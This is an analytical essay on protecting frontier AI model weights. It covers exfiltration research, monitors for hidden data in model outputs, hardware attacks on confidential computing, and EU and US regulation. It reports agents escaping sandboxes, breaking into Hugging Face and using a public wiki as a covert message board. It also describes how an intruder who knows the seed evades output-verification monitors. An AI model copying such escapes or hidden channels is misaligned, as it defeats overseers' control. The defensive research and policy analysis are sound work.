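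One way to limit the burden is to apply the strictest rules to fewer models. *Closing the AI Security Gap* suggests starting with internal models that pose more risk than the company's public ones, such as versions without safeguards and models with access to training systems, and protecting them at roughly SL4. This is sensible, and the burden would be fairly small for experimental models that only a small team uses. It would be greater for the models that write the company's code and run its experiments, because hundreds of researchers may rely on those every day.

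Governments could also help pay for better security, since a provider bears the full cost while much of the benefit goes to people who will never be its customers. Thiergart suggests offering cheaper electricity or exemptions from building regulations to companies that reach a certain security level. Money alone may not persuade a company that thinks it is in a race, but AI companies badly want power and building permits.

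An isolated network run by a few trusted custodians would keep the most capable models away from spies, but also from everyone else. Outsiders already see very little of the models that companies use internally. RAND thinks SL5 will probably require government agencies to help protect these models, and agencies that help may also gain privileged access to them. A small group of executives and officials could then have abilities that voters, competitors and courts know almost nothing about.

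A provider can have good security without this much secrecy. Outside evaluators can test a model through a guarded interface without being able to copy it, and the provider can publish the results. The rule that two people must approve sensitive operations restrains a rogue executive as well as a spy, but it doesn't stop a company's leaders from misusing a model together. Strong security therefore makes outside oversight more important, and the SL5 draft doesn't provide for it.

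SL3 seems worth its cost for any frontier provider. It addresses the insiders, careless suppliers and reused access that have caused trouble, and it lets people keep working remotely. SL5 is a harder decision because providers would have to order the chips and design the buildings years before knowing whether they need them. Keeping SL5 possible could be good value if it mostly means choosing better chips and sites for data centres that providers will build anyway, but the SL5 draft doesn't estimate the cost.

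## Experiments on keeping weights inside a data centre

The SL5 draft limits how much data can leave the areas that hold the most sensitive models. A model's answers are tiny compared with its weights, so a provider can cap outgoing traffic at roughly what its customers need. An intruder who controls the servers then has to send the weights out slowly. Researchers have been testing how long such a cap delays a theft, and how a provider could detect stolen data hidden in ordinary answers.

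### How long a theft would take

A hypothetical model with one trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, takes up 2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. An intruder who can send out 10 gigabytes a day unnoticed needs 200 days to copy all the weights. Compressing them by a factor of 16 cuts this to 12.5 days, and by a factor of 100 to 2 days.

The delay helps only if the provider is looking for intruders. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, use a simple formula for this. If the provider has the same chance p of noticing the theft each day, the thief succeeds with probability (1 − p)^T, where T is the number of days. For the illustrative model, this gives:

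| Weights | Size | Days needed | Thief succeeds if p is 1% | Thief succeeds if p is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 2 terabytes | 200 | 13% | Under 0.01% |
| Compressed 16 times | 125 gigabytes | 12.5 | 88% | 53% |
| Compressed 100 times | 20 gigabytes | 2 | 98% | 90% |

Brown and colleagues assume that p is only 0.1%, because attackers would keep their activity low. In that case even the 200-day theft succeeds about four times in five, so a cap does little without good monitoring. However, a model that takes most of a year to steal may be out of date by the time the theft is complete.

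The cap also has to cover the whole data centre. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* that an intruder who controlled 10,000 servers could have each one leak a ten-thousandth of the weights and finish before anyone had time to react.

A provider that sells pictures and speech needs a much higher cap on outgoing data than one that sells only text. Brown and colleagues consider a model of 1.8 trillion parameters and a thief who receives the answers through up to 200,000 accounts, with a tenth of each answer carrying hidden data. At those upper limits, they calculate that stealing the model would take about 6,000 days if each account receives ten pages of text a day. Adding one image a day cuts this to 118 days, and adding half an hour of audio cuts it to 6 days. They suggest, as one remedy, keeping the language model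 on servers that send out only text and producing the speech and images elsewhere.

### How small a thief can make the weights

Companies already compress models to make them cheaper to run, usually by no more than about a factor of four. They can't easily go further, because a compressed model has to answer quickly every time someone uses it. A thief needs to rebuild the full-size model only once, and can then spend a lot of time and computing power on further training to repair the damage from compression. Brown and colleagues tested how much smaller the weights can get if rebuilding them can be slow and take a lot of computing power.

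The researchers ran their main tests on two small open-weight models from Alibaba, Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2-7B. To repair the smaller one, they trained it on one billion tokens, about 0.01% of its original training data. They then gave both models MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which random guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Bits per parameter | Compression | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | None | 56.5% |
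| | 2.03 | 8 times | 55.5% |
| | 1.15 | 14 times | 54.9% |
| | 0.58 | 28 times | 48.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | None | 70.5% |
| | 3.01 | 5 times | 65.5% |
| | 2.26 | 7 times | 61.2% |
| | 1.5 | 11 times | 48.5% |

The researchers also gave the same repair training to a model with random weights. It scored no better than guessing, so the knowledge in the rebuilt models came from the compressed weights, not the repair training.

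The paper overstates the result at 1.15 bits by describing it as 16-fold compression with no loss of performance. The compression is closer to 14-fold. The exam score fell by only 1.6 points, but the model became clearly worse at predicting ordinary web text, typically assigning the correct next token about a third less probability than the original did.

The larger model lost more quality with less compression, perhaps because the researchers repaired it with only 50 million tokens.

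The evidence for 100-fold compression is weaker and comes from measuring how far the compressed weights differ from the originals. On that measure, larger models tended to compress better, and Meta's Llama-3-70B changed very little even at 0.1 bits per parameter, or 160-fold compression. But the researchers did not have the resources to test whether the rebuilt Llama model could still answer questions.

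A defender should probably plan for a thief who can shrink the weights at least tenfold, and treat 100-fold as possible. Tenfold compression would cut the time needed to get the illustrative model's weights out from 200 days to 20. The thief would have to compress the weights on the provider's own servers, where the provider might notice the extra work, but the study's formula doesn't account for this.

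### Three ways of changing the weights

Brown and colleagues then tried three defences that alter the weights. In the first, they trained a model so that its weights looked more random, which makes them harder to compress. This made compression only 3–10% less effective, which would add about a day at most to a 12.5-day theft.

The second defence rearranges the weights at regular intervals without changing how the model behaves, so pieces stolen before and after a rearrangement don't fit together. However, the researchers found a way to undo the rearrangement, and recovered a working layer of one model in only tens of training steps. Recovering a whole model seemed much harder, so the defence may still slow a thief down.

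The researchers considered the third defence, a forensic watermark, the most promising. The provider hides a short code in the weights that records where and when that copy was in use. If the weights turn up later, the code shows which data centre they came from. Adding the code to a layer took a tenth of a second, and they could still read it perfectly after further training on 1.2 million tokens.

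That test was fairly gentle. The thief in the same study uses up to a billion tokens to repair a model, about 800 times as many as that test used, and the researchers did not test deliberate attempts to remove the watermark. A watermark can't stop a theft, and it helps afterwards only if the provider can examine the stolen copy, which a spy agency running the model in secret would not allow.

### Checking answers against a trusted copy

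A cap can't separate a customer's answer from stolen data hidden inside it. An intruder who controls the server could hide the data in the choice of words. When two words fit almost equally well, one can stand for 0 and the other for 1. An accomplice with an ordinary account collects the answers and decodes them. The text still reads normally, so a filter for strange messages would probably miss the hidden data.

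Rinberg and colleagues, one of whom works at Anthropic, detect such messages by repeating the model's work. The software uses a number called a seed to pick each token at random according to the model's probabilities, and the same seed should always produce the same choice. The provider can therefore record each prompt, answer and seed, and have a separate, trusted server rerun a random sample. This takes less computing time than producing the answers, because the trusted server can check every token of a finished answer in one pass.

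Even uncompromised servers sometimes produce different tokens from the same input, because computers round numbers, and rounding in a different order can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen. The researchers score how plausible each token is, allowing for these errors. An intruder can't hide anything without risking an alarm where only one token is plausible, but a choice between two plausible tokens can carry one bit. In the experiments, only about 2% of positions left such a choice.

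The method performed well on Qwen3-30B-A3B, one of four open-weight models tested. An intruder trying to avoid detection could use less than 0.5% of outgoing traffic for stolen data. With a 1-terabyte model and about a terabyte of outgoing traffic a day, stealing the weights would take more than 200 days instead of one. The 0.5% figure is an upper limit on the leak, so a real intruder would probably take even longer. But compressing the weights by a factor of 16 would cut the minimum to about 12 days.

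The paper gives two false-alarm rates, 1% in the abstract and 0.01% in the introduction. Both rates are per token. If the errors are independent, a 1% rate would flag almost every honest answer of 500 tokens, and a 0.01% rate would flag about one in 20.

Commercial services may also be harder to check than a laboratory setup. When the researchers sent the same prompt and seed to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini 1,000 times, the answers branched at about 5% of positions, compared with 0.2% for a Llama model on their own equipment. An intruder can use each extra branching point to hide data.

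The method also works only if the intruder cannot alter the logs or the trusted server, choose the seeds, or predict which answers the provider will check. The intruder must also have no other way to send signals, such as delaying some answers by a fraction of a second.

### An alarm that can run indefinitely

Even a test that is rarely wrong will eventually raise a false alarm if a provider runs it all day. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) set Rinberg and colleagues' earlier method to raise an alarm at the first token it classed as dangerous. It raised a false alarm on nearly every honest stream of 250 answers. This setup is slightly harsh, because Rinberg and colleagues had left providers to decide how to combine the scores of many tokens.

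The new method combines evidence from many answers into one score. Suppose 10% of honest answers contain a suspicious mismatch. The monitor starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 5.5 after each answer with a mismatch, and halves it after each answer without one. For honest traffic the average multiplier is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the score does not grow on average. It can still rise by luck, but under a theorem called Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 200 is at most 1 in 200, however long the monitor runs.

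The real monitor adjusts the size of its bets as it goes and averages seven scores that respond to different kinds of mismatch. It raises an alarm when the average reaches 200, which limits the chance of any false alarm to 0.5% if honest traffic was measured accurately. Another 0.5% allows for errors in that measurement, so the overall limit is 1%. This limit holds only while customers' prompts and the provider's software stay much the same. If either changes, the provider may have to measure honest traffic again.

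The monitor always caught an intruder who didn't know the seed, after a median of 6 to 14 answers depending on the model. An intruder who knows the seed can choose to hide data only where honest mismatches are common, which was much harder to detect. The monitor caught the fastest version of this attack every time on two models, but only 1.7% of the time on a third. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it never caught the attack within 250 answers. The results for intruders who know the seed matter more, because an intruder who has taken over a server may well know it.

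The undetected attack on Qwen3-30B-A3B carried about 0.03 bits per token. At that rate, a thief would need about 33 trillion tokens to steal the illustrative model in its 125-gigabyte form. This would take 68 years with 200,000 accounts that each receive ten pages a day. But accounts that run coding agents might receive a hundred times as much text and could finish in about eight months.

Small secrets would get out much sooner. A 256-bit encryption key needs only about 8,500 tokens, or fewer than 20 answers of the experiment's maximum length. Rinberg and colleagues describe how a thief could copy an encrypted backup of the weights from a less protected system and smuggle only the key out of the main one. A provider therefore needs to limit traffic from its backup systems too.

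Providers can also make hidden messages harder to read by withholding the model's probabilities for alternative tokens. The accomplice in these experiments needs those probabilities, and Anthropic's main interface doesn't provide them. An intruder could get around this with a simpler code, but would have to send data more slowly.

### Encrypting the model while it runs

Caps and checks are for an intruder who can already read the weights. Confidential computing, one of RAND's SL4 measures, is meant to prevent the intruder from reading them at all by keeping them in a protected area of the hardware called a trusted execution environment.

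*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes what this guarantees when an Intel processor works with Nvidia's Blackwell chips:

- **Confidentiality:** the hardware encrypts the protected memory with keys that the operating system never has. It also encrypts the links between the processor and the AI chips, and between one AI chip and another.
- **Integrity:** the hardware detects attempts to alter or swap the contents of memory.
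- **Attestation:** the hardware issues a report on what it is running, which someone elsewhere can verify. The AI chip releases its keys for the session only after this check succeeds.

Attestation could also help against hidden messages, because a server should fail the check if an intruder has changed its software. It can't help if the approved software has a flaw. Thiergart and colleagues add that current chips have no defence against an attacker who combines several permitted operations to get data out.

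Someone who can open the computer may be able to defeat the encryption. In 2025 researchers disclosed two such attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that both use an interposer, a small device that sits between a memory module and its slot. TEE.fail records the encrypted data as it passes and works out secrets from patterns in it. Battering RAM extracts secrets by making several memory addresses lead to the same physical location.

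Both attacks work because current processors encrypt the same data the same way each time it is written to the same address, so an attacker can recognise it. An older Intel design for consumer computers varied the encryption at each write and resisted such attacks. Software can't add this to existing processors, so a proper fix requires new hardware.

Installing an interposer requires physical access, so a remote hacker can't do it. Guarded data centres make it hard for anyone else, though a bribed technician might manage it. The risk is greater when a provider puts its model on a customer's own computers, in a building the customer controls. Gekker and colleagues count such installations among the benefits of confidential computing, because the provider could keep its weights secret on hardware it doesn't own. The two attacks make that benefit doubtful for the most valuable models, at least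 until the hardware changes.

### A sealed module for the weights

Gekker and colleagues also propose a more drastic solution, a "secure weight module". This would be a sealed device that stores the weights and does all the computing with them. It resembles the hardware security modules that companies use to guard cryptographic keys, but it would need something close to a full AI chip inside.

The module would have no operating system and would accept only the few commands needed to run the model. The weights would be stored in write-once memory, and fixed circuits would keep them apart from the prompts and answers. A separate monitor would check that the chip performed only valid operations. If someone tried to open the case, the module would erase its secrets.

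Its main advantage is simplicity. A conventional trusted execution environment relies on dozens of components, and a flaw in any of them may expose the weights. A device that does much less would be easier to check, perhaps with a mathematical proof.

The existing US standard for tamper-resistant devices was not designed to stop state attackers, and leading firms estimate that adequate protection would take 18 months to four years to develop. The whole module is probably several years from production. Its designers would also have to decide who holds the keys and how to update the device without creating a weak point. They hope to keep the loss of speed below about 10%. Even a perfect module would have to output the model's answers, so it wouldn't prevent distillation.

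### What providers use today

Anthropic limits outgoing data, a measure it announced in May 2025. Its systems can block traffic that suggests someone is sending out weights. The company expected to lower the limits "over time" until stealing the weights undetected became very difficult, so they were not yet that low. It also said that setting the limits had forced it to learn how data leaves its internal systems, which made it better at detecting and responding to intruders. The limits are part of a set of measures, including two-person authorisation, that Anthropic designed against attackers other than states.

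Nvidia, Intel and AMD already sell hardware for confidential computing. Gekker and colleagues report that Microsoft is working with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic, to run models on it, but they describe the gap between demonstrations and everyday use as substantial. There is no common standard for attestation, and security staff have trouble investigating incidents inside an area that nobody can look into. Most of this work covers only finished models, although training systems hold equally valuable checkpoints.

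Checking answers against a trusted copy is still experimental. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that Ulyssean and Amodo have built prototypes of network taps, devices that intercept a server's traffic. A provider could use them to record prompts and answers for checking. The sealed module is only a proposal, and the compression study's three defences have been tested only in small experiments.

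RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes data centres meant to stop the strongest state attackers. They would have strictly separated systems and data diodes, devices that let data pass in only one direction. RAND says providers could build them now with proven technology. But because the software would be fixed and connections to the outside world would be limited, RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. They would not suit a public chatbot whose provider updates it every few weeks.

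## What laws and company commitments require of providers

Anthropic voluntarily limits the data that leaves its systems. The European Union has the most detailed legal requirements for protecting AI models. California requires large providers to publish a security plan and follow it, and a similar New York law takes effect in January 2027. The US federal government mostly asks for cooperation.

### The European Union's AI Act

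Article 55 of the AI Act covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones on the European market. The law presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider must ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, and report serious incidents without undue delay.

The Act doesn't define "adequate". The details are in a code of practice from July 2025, which providers can sign to show that they comply. A provider that doesn't sign still has to satisfy Article 55 another way. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign.

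The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires a provider to start by setting a "security goal" that names the attackers it intends to stop. The goal must cover insiders and non-state outsiders, and the chapter describes the outsiders as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. This description closely matches the attackers RAND had in mind for SL3. The goal must also cover any other attackers the provider expects, given what its models can do. This last requirement doesn't mention states, but the maker of a model like Mythos 5 would have trouble arguing that no foreign intelligence service wants it.

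The provider then has to take measures that meet the goal. The code lists these among others:

| Aim | Measures |
|---|---|
| Keep intruders off the network | Login with more than a password, limits on sharing accounts, regular software updates |
| Protect unreleased weights | A register of every device that holds them, encryption, alerts if someone copies them to an unmanaged device |
| Control access to unreleased weights through software | Explicit permission for each person and program, checked at least every six months, and limits on output |
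| Stop insiders | Background checks, staff training, sandboxes around models, checks for tampering with training data |
| Test the defences | Mock attacks, rewards for outsiders who report flaws, outside reviews if the provider lacks the expertise |

A provider may replace any of these measures with another that achieves the same aim. It must justify the change in a confidential report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and explain how its security compares with guidance such as RAND's. The security rules stop applying once the provider publishes or deletes the weights. They also exempt any model less capable than one anyone can download.

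The code counts AI models as possible insiders. It uses the term self-exfiltration for a model getting its own weights out of secure storage, and requires sandboxes to reduce the risk. OpenAI's agents escaped their sandboxes in July 2026, so the protection depends on how well the sandbox contains the model. The definition is also fairly narrow, because agents that take over a research cluster, as OpenAI's did, have not exfiltrated themselves unless they also reach weights or something closely associated with them.

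### Enforcement since August 2026

Article 55 has applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German article on threatened recalls, describes the new powers. The Commission can demand documents, test models, order a provider to reduce risks and, in extreme cases, withdraw a model from the European market. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a provider for a misleading answer to a request for information.

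The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55. More than 30 companies received requests, mainly ones that were not already in informal contact with the office. The Commission has not said whether OpenAI or Anthropic received one.

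The Commission took a tougher tone on 11 September, when its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". A few days earlier, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. OpenAI had filed an incident report about this, but Regnier would not say when the report arrived. The date matters because OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about the incident for weeks before the company confirmed it. No fine or recall seems to have followed.

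The office is small for this work. Its model evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, as Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The experts who led the drafting of the security chapter had called for 100 people in the AI safety unit. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) see a broader problem in the Act's heavy dependence on companies' own disclosures and occasional checks, since agents can act at any time. A security team can barely keep up with agents inside its own company, so a regulator reading reports a month later can punish carelessness but has little chance of stopping anything.

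### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main security duty applies to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document on how they manage catastrophic risks. The framework must describe "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" against unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders or outsiders, according to the text in AGORA's archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

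The law sets no minimum for those practices, but a company can be fined for breaking its promises, so one that promises less runs less risk of a fine. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, whereas the EU's 3% of turnover would be $600 million for a company with $20 billion in turnover. A developer may remove details from the published framework to protect its trade secrets or security, provided it describes what kind of material it removed and why. Developers must also send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

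SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Four kinds of event count:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from certain causes
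- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The first item is narrow. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the best model in California and used them secretly, the developer would not have to report the theft under that item until someone was hurt.

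The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 had a much broader list of reportable incidents. It included theft of weights, the critical failure of technical or administrative controls, and "unauthorized use of a frontier model", but only when the incident gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. The New York law still has a shorter reporting deadline, 72 hours, and creates an oversight office. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* notes that the law, like SB 53, targets large frontier developers.

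### Federal orders

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, two days before companies had to start complying. The rule would have governed a provider's own decisions to send weights abroad, such as to a foreign data centre. It would have done less to prevent theft, because thieves would ignore the licence requirement. The government can still use its export powers against particular models, as it did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026.

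President Trump's Executive Order 14409, from the same month, takes a voluntary approach. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), national security agencies develop classified tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks, and the director of the NSA decides which models score high enough to be "covered frontier models". Participating developers then give the government access for up to 30 days before the first release to trusted partners. The order does not allow the government to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

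Companies may not feel free to refuse government testing, however. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system, and pointed out in October that the administration had not published the framework, so it may contain security conditions that outsiders don't know about. But the tests measure what a model can do to other people's systems, not how well the provider guards the model. Testing also gives more people access to unreleased models, so the agencies' logins need protecting too.

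Congress has not passed a general security law for AI providers. In September Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner proposed a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*). For now, federal law mostly helps providers after a theft, through prosecutions like that of Linwei Ding.

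### Would Anthropic have had to report the Mythos incident?

The outsiders who used Mythos Preview in April 2026 took no weights and, as far as anyone knows, harmed nobody. Anthropic probably did not have to report the incident under any of these rules.

The EU AI Act defines an incident as serious only if it leads to harm, such as death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) goes further by requiring its signatories to send an initial report within five days of learning that their model's involvement led to "a serious cybersecurity breach", including cyberattacks and the exfiltration of weights.

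The code's reporting duty covers breaches that the model's involvement led to, but in April the intruders were after the model itself, Mythos Preview. They also didn't move any weights out of storage. If the group had used the model to attack a company, Anthropic would have had a clear duty to report it. Someone could still argue that strangers using a restricted cyber model is a reportable breach, because the code's security rules are meant to address "unauthorised access" as well as theft.

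Anthropic might instead have had to update its confidential report on the model. The code requires an update when events seriously undermine the provider's reasons for considering a model's risks acceptable, and it gives "near misses" as an example. If Anthropic's case for releasing Mythos Preview to its partners relied on keeping everyone else out, the April incident undermined that case. The requirement would apply only if the limited release counted as putting the model on the European market, which is uncertain. The Commission also had no power to enforce the rules in April.

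It is much clearer that California's law did not require a report, because the group had no access to the weights, nobody was injured, and the model did not deceive Anthropic. New York's law was not yet in force, and its final version would probably not have required a report either. The original New York bill might have, since this was plainly unauthorised use. Anthropic would have had to argue that letting strangers use a model that could build exploits did not demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm. That would have been difficult, because it had restricted the model over that risk. The federal order came two months later and is voluntary.

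The same test gives some odd results for other events:

| Event | EU code | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders use a restricted model and harm nobody | Probably no report | No report |
| A spy copies the weights and harms nobody | Report within five days | No report |
| A provider's agents break into another company, as at Hugging Face | Report within five days | Only if the agents' behaviour counts as dangerous deception |
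| An employee copies chip designs, as at Google | Probably no report | No report |
| A competitor distils a model through thousands of false accounts | Probably no report | No report |

OpenAI linked its tests to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July, so it had until 25 July to report under the code. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from "a company blog post", according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report by the Chinese business outlet Yicai. OpenAI may still have met the deadline, since it could have published the post first and then reported within the five days.

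Lawmakers had good reason to concentrate on weights, but a restricted release depends on keeping unapproved users out. The EU code gives "limiting API access to vetted users" as an example of a safety measure but doesn't clearly require a report when that measure fails. Its rule about explicit permission for each person might have prevented the April incident, if "access to model parameters" through software includes ordinary requests to the model. The mention of output limits suggests that it does, but the wording is vague and a company could disagree.

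### What the companies promise

Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. California law now requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) lists the versions in force that November. The five American frameworks differ a good deal in how precisely they describe the attackers they are meant to stop.

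| Company and framework | Attackers it plans to stop | What triggers stronger protection |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 | Criminals, corporate spies and some insiders, but not states that target it specifically | The model could significantly help people with basic training make weapons of mass destruction, or could automate a junior researcher's work |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | Lists security practices without committing to a RAND level | "High" ability in biology and chemistry, hacking or AI self-improvement |
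| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | Recommends RAND levels, from SL2 for most misuse risks up to SL4 for automated AI research | The model reaches a defined "critical capability level" |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework 1.1 | Hackers in general, with no type of attacker specified | The model could contribute to a catastrophe through hacking or weapons |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework | A "motivated non-state actor" | No separate security tiers |

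The institute listed no framework for DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Z.ai. Z.ai, then known as Zhipu, had promised to publish one when it signed the 2024 Seoul summit commitments. Without a public framework, outsiders have no published security commitments to check, but this doesn't prove that a company's security is poor.

Google DeepMind has since raised its standard for misuse risks from SL2 to "Security Level 2+" in version 3.1 of its framework. Anthropic loosened its own framework in February 2026, when the third version dropped an earlier promise not to train more powerful models unless it had adequate safeguards ready. The company argued that pausing would do little good if less careful competitors continued.

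In May 2025, days before announcing that Claude Opus 4 needed the stronger level of protection, Anthropic also narrowed a security promise. The promise no longer covered threats from insiders who had standing access to systems that process weights, or who could request it. These insiders could do the most damage. A company may reasonably admit that it can't stop them yet, but the timing made it look as though Anthropic had changed the requirement to one it could meet. The EU code partly addresses this by requiring signatories to include insiders in their security goal.

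*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve frameworks in December 2025 on 65 criteria, drawn partly from aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best commitment on every criterion would have scored 54%. The paper also found that some commitments had become weaker without clear justification, and that several companies measure their risk relative to their competitors' risk. OpenAI's framework, for example, allows it to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without similar safeguards. If every company does this, standards can fall across the industry without any company breaking its commitments.

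Low scores don't necessarily mean poor security, because they measure what the frameworks promise. A company with strong security but a vague framework would score badly. But the results on oversight are hard to dismiss. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, and most had no dedicated executive in charge of risk. Anthropic, which has a "responsible scaling officer", scored 75% on that point. OpenAI's framework lists outside security audits among its possible controls, but companies generally judge for themselves whether they have kept their promises.

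### Should standards and audits be compulsory?

Audits would help most with routine problems that a busy company overlooks. Even without access to the weights, an auditor could have compared the accounts that could reach Mythos Preview with Anthropic's list of approved users, or asked OpenAI to prove that its hacking tests couldn't reach the internet.

A legal minimum would also protect careful companies from competitors that save money by skipping precautions. When a provider can rewrite its own rules, it has a harder time justifying expensive precautions to investors, especially if a competitor has just dropped them.

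The audits are of little use unless they are independent. The Federation of American Scientists criticises the federal order for letting the director of the NSA both set the standard and decide which models meet it. The Federation recommends bringing in federally funded research centres, which already have secure buildings and don't depend on AI companies for money. Its proposal covers tests of models, but the same centres could probably inspect a provider's security too.

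The usual objection to security audits is that companies will learn to pass them instead of improving their security. The allegedly fake security credentials from Delve may already be an example. Detailed standards also go out of date, as RAND's 2024 lists have. To avoid this, the EU code states aims and allows alternative ways of meeting them, but an inspector will find it harder to show that a company missed an aim than that it skipped a specific step.

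Security teams also worry about describing their defences to outsiders. California lets companies redact what they publish, and the EU keeps the full reports confidential. This is sensible, but the public then has to trust the regulator. The AI Office will also hold detailed descriptions of how the world's leading providers protect their models, and a spy might find it easier to break into the office than into the providers. Outside auditors create a similar risk, and two of the 2026 incidents involved people or companies that were testing Anthropic's models.

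The cost to smaller firms depends mostly on which firms the law covers. The lead drafters of the EU chapter assumed that it would cover only 5 to 15 providers, but they cited estimates that hundreds of models could pass the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold within a few years. They wanted the Commission to raise the threshold or add other criteria. California's revenue test spares start-ups, which is a little strange as a security rule because a good model is worth stealing even if the company that made it has little revenue.

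There may not be enough competent auditors. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required annual outside audits starting in 2030, a date chosen to give the new profession time to grow, according to a State Assembly analysis. The final law dropped the requirement. Audits limited at first to the few companies that train the most capable models would need far fewer auditors and could begin much sooner.

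Compulsory audits seem worthwhile for those few companies if the audits focus on what outsiders can verify, such as who can reach each restricted model and whether test environments are sealed. The reporting rules need a smaller change. Lawmakers could require providers to report any unauthorised use of a model whose release they have restricted for safety reasons, even if nobody took the weights. Limiting the duty to restricted models would spare regulators a report on every stolen API key.
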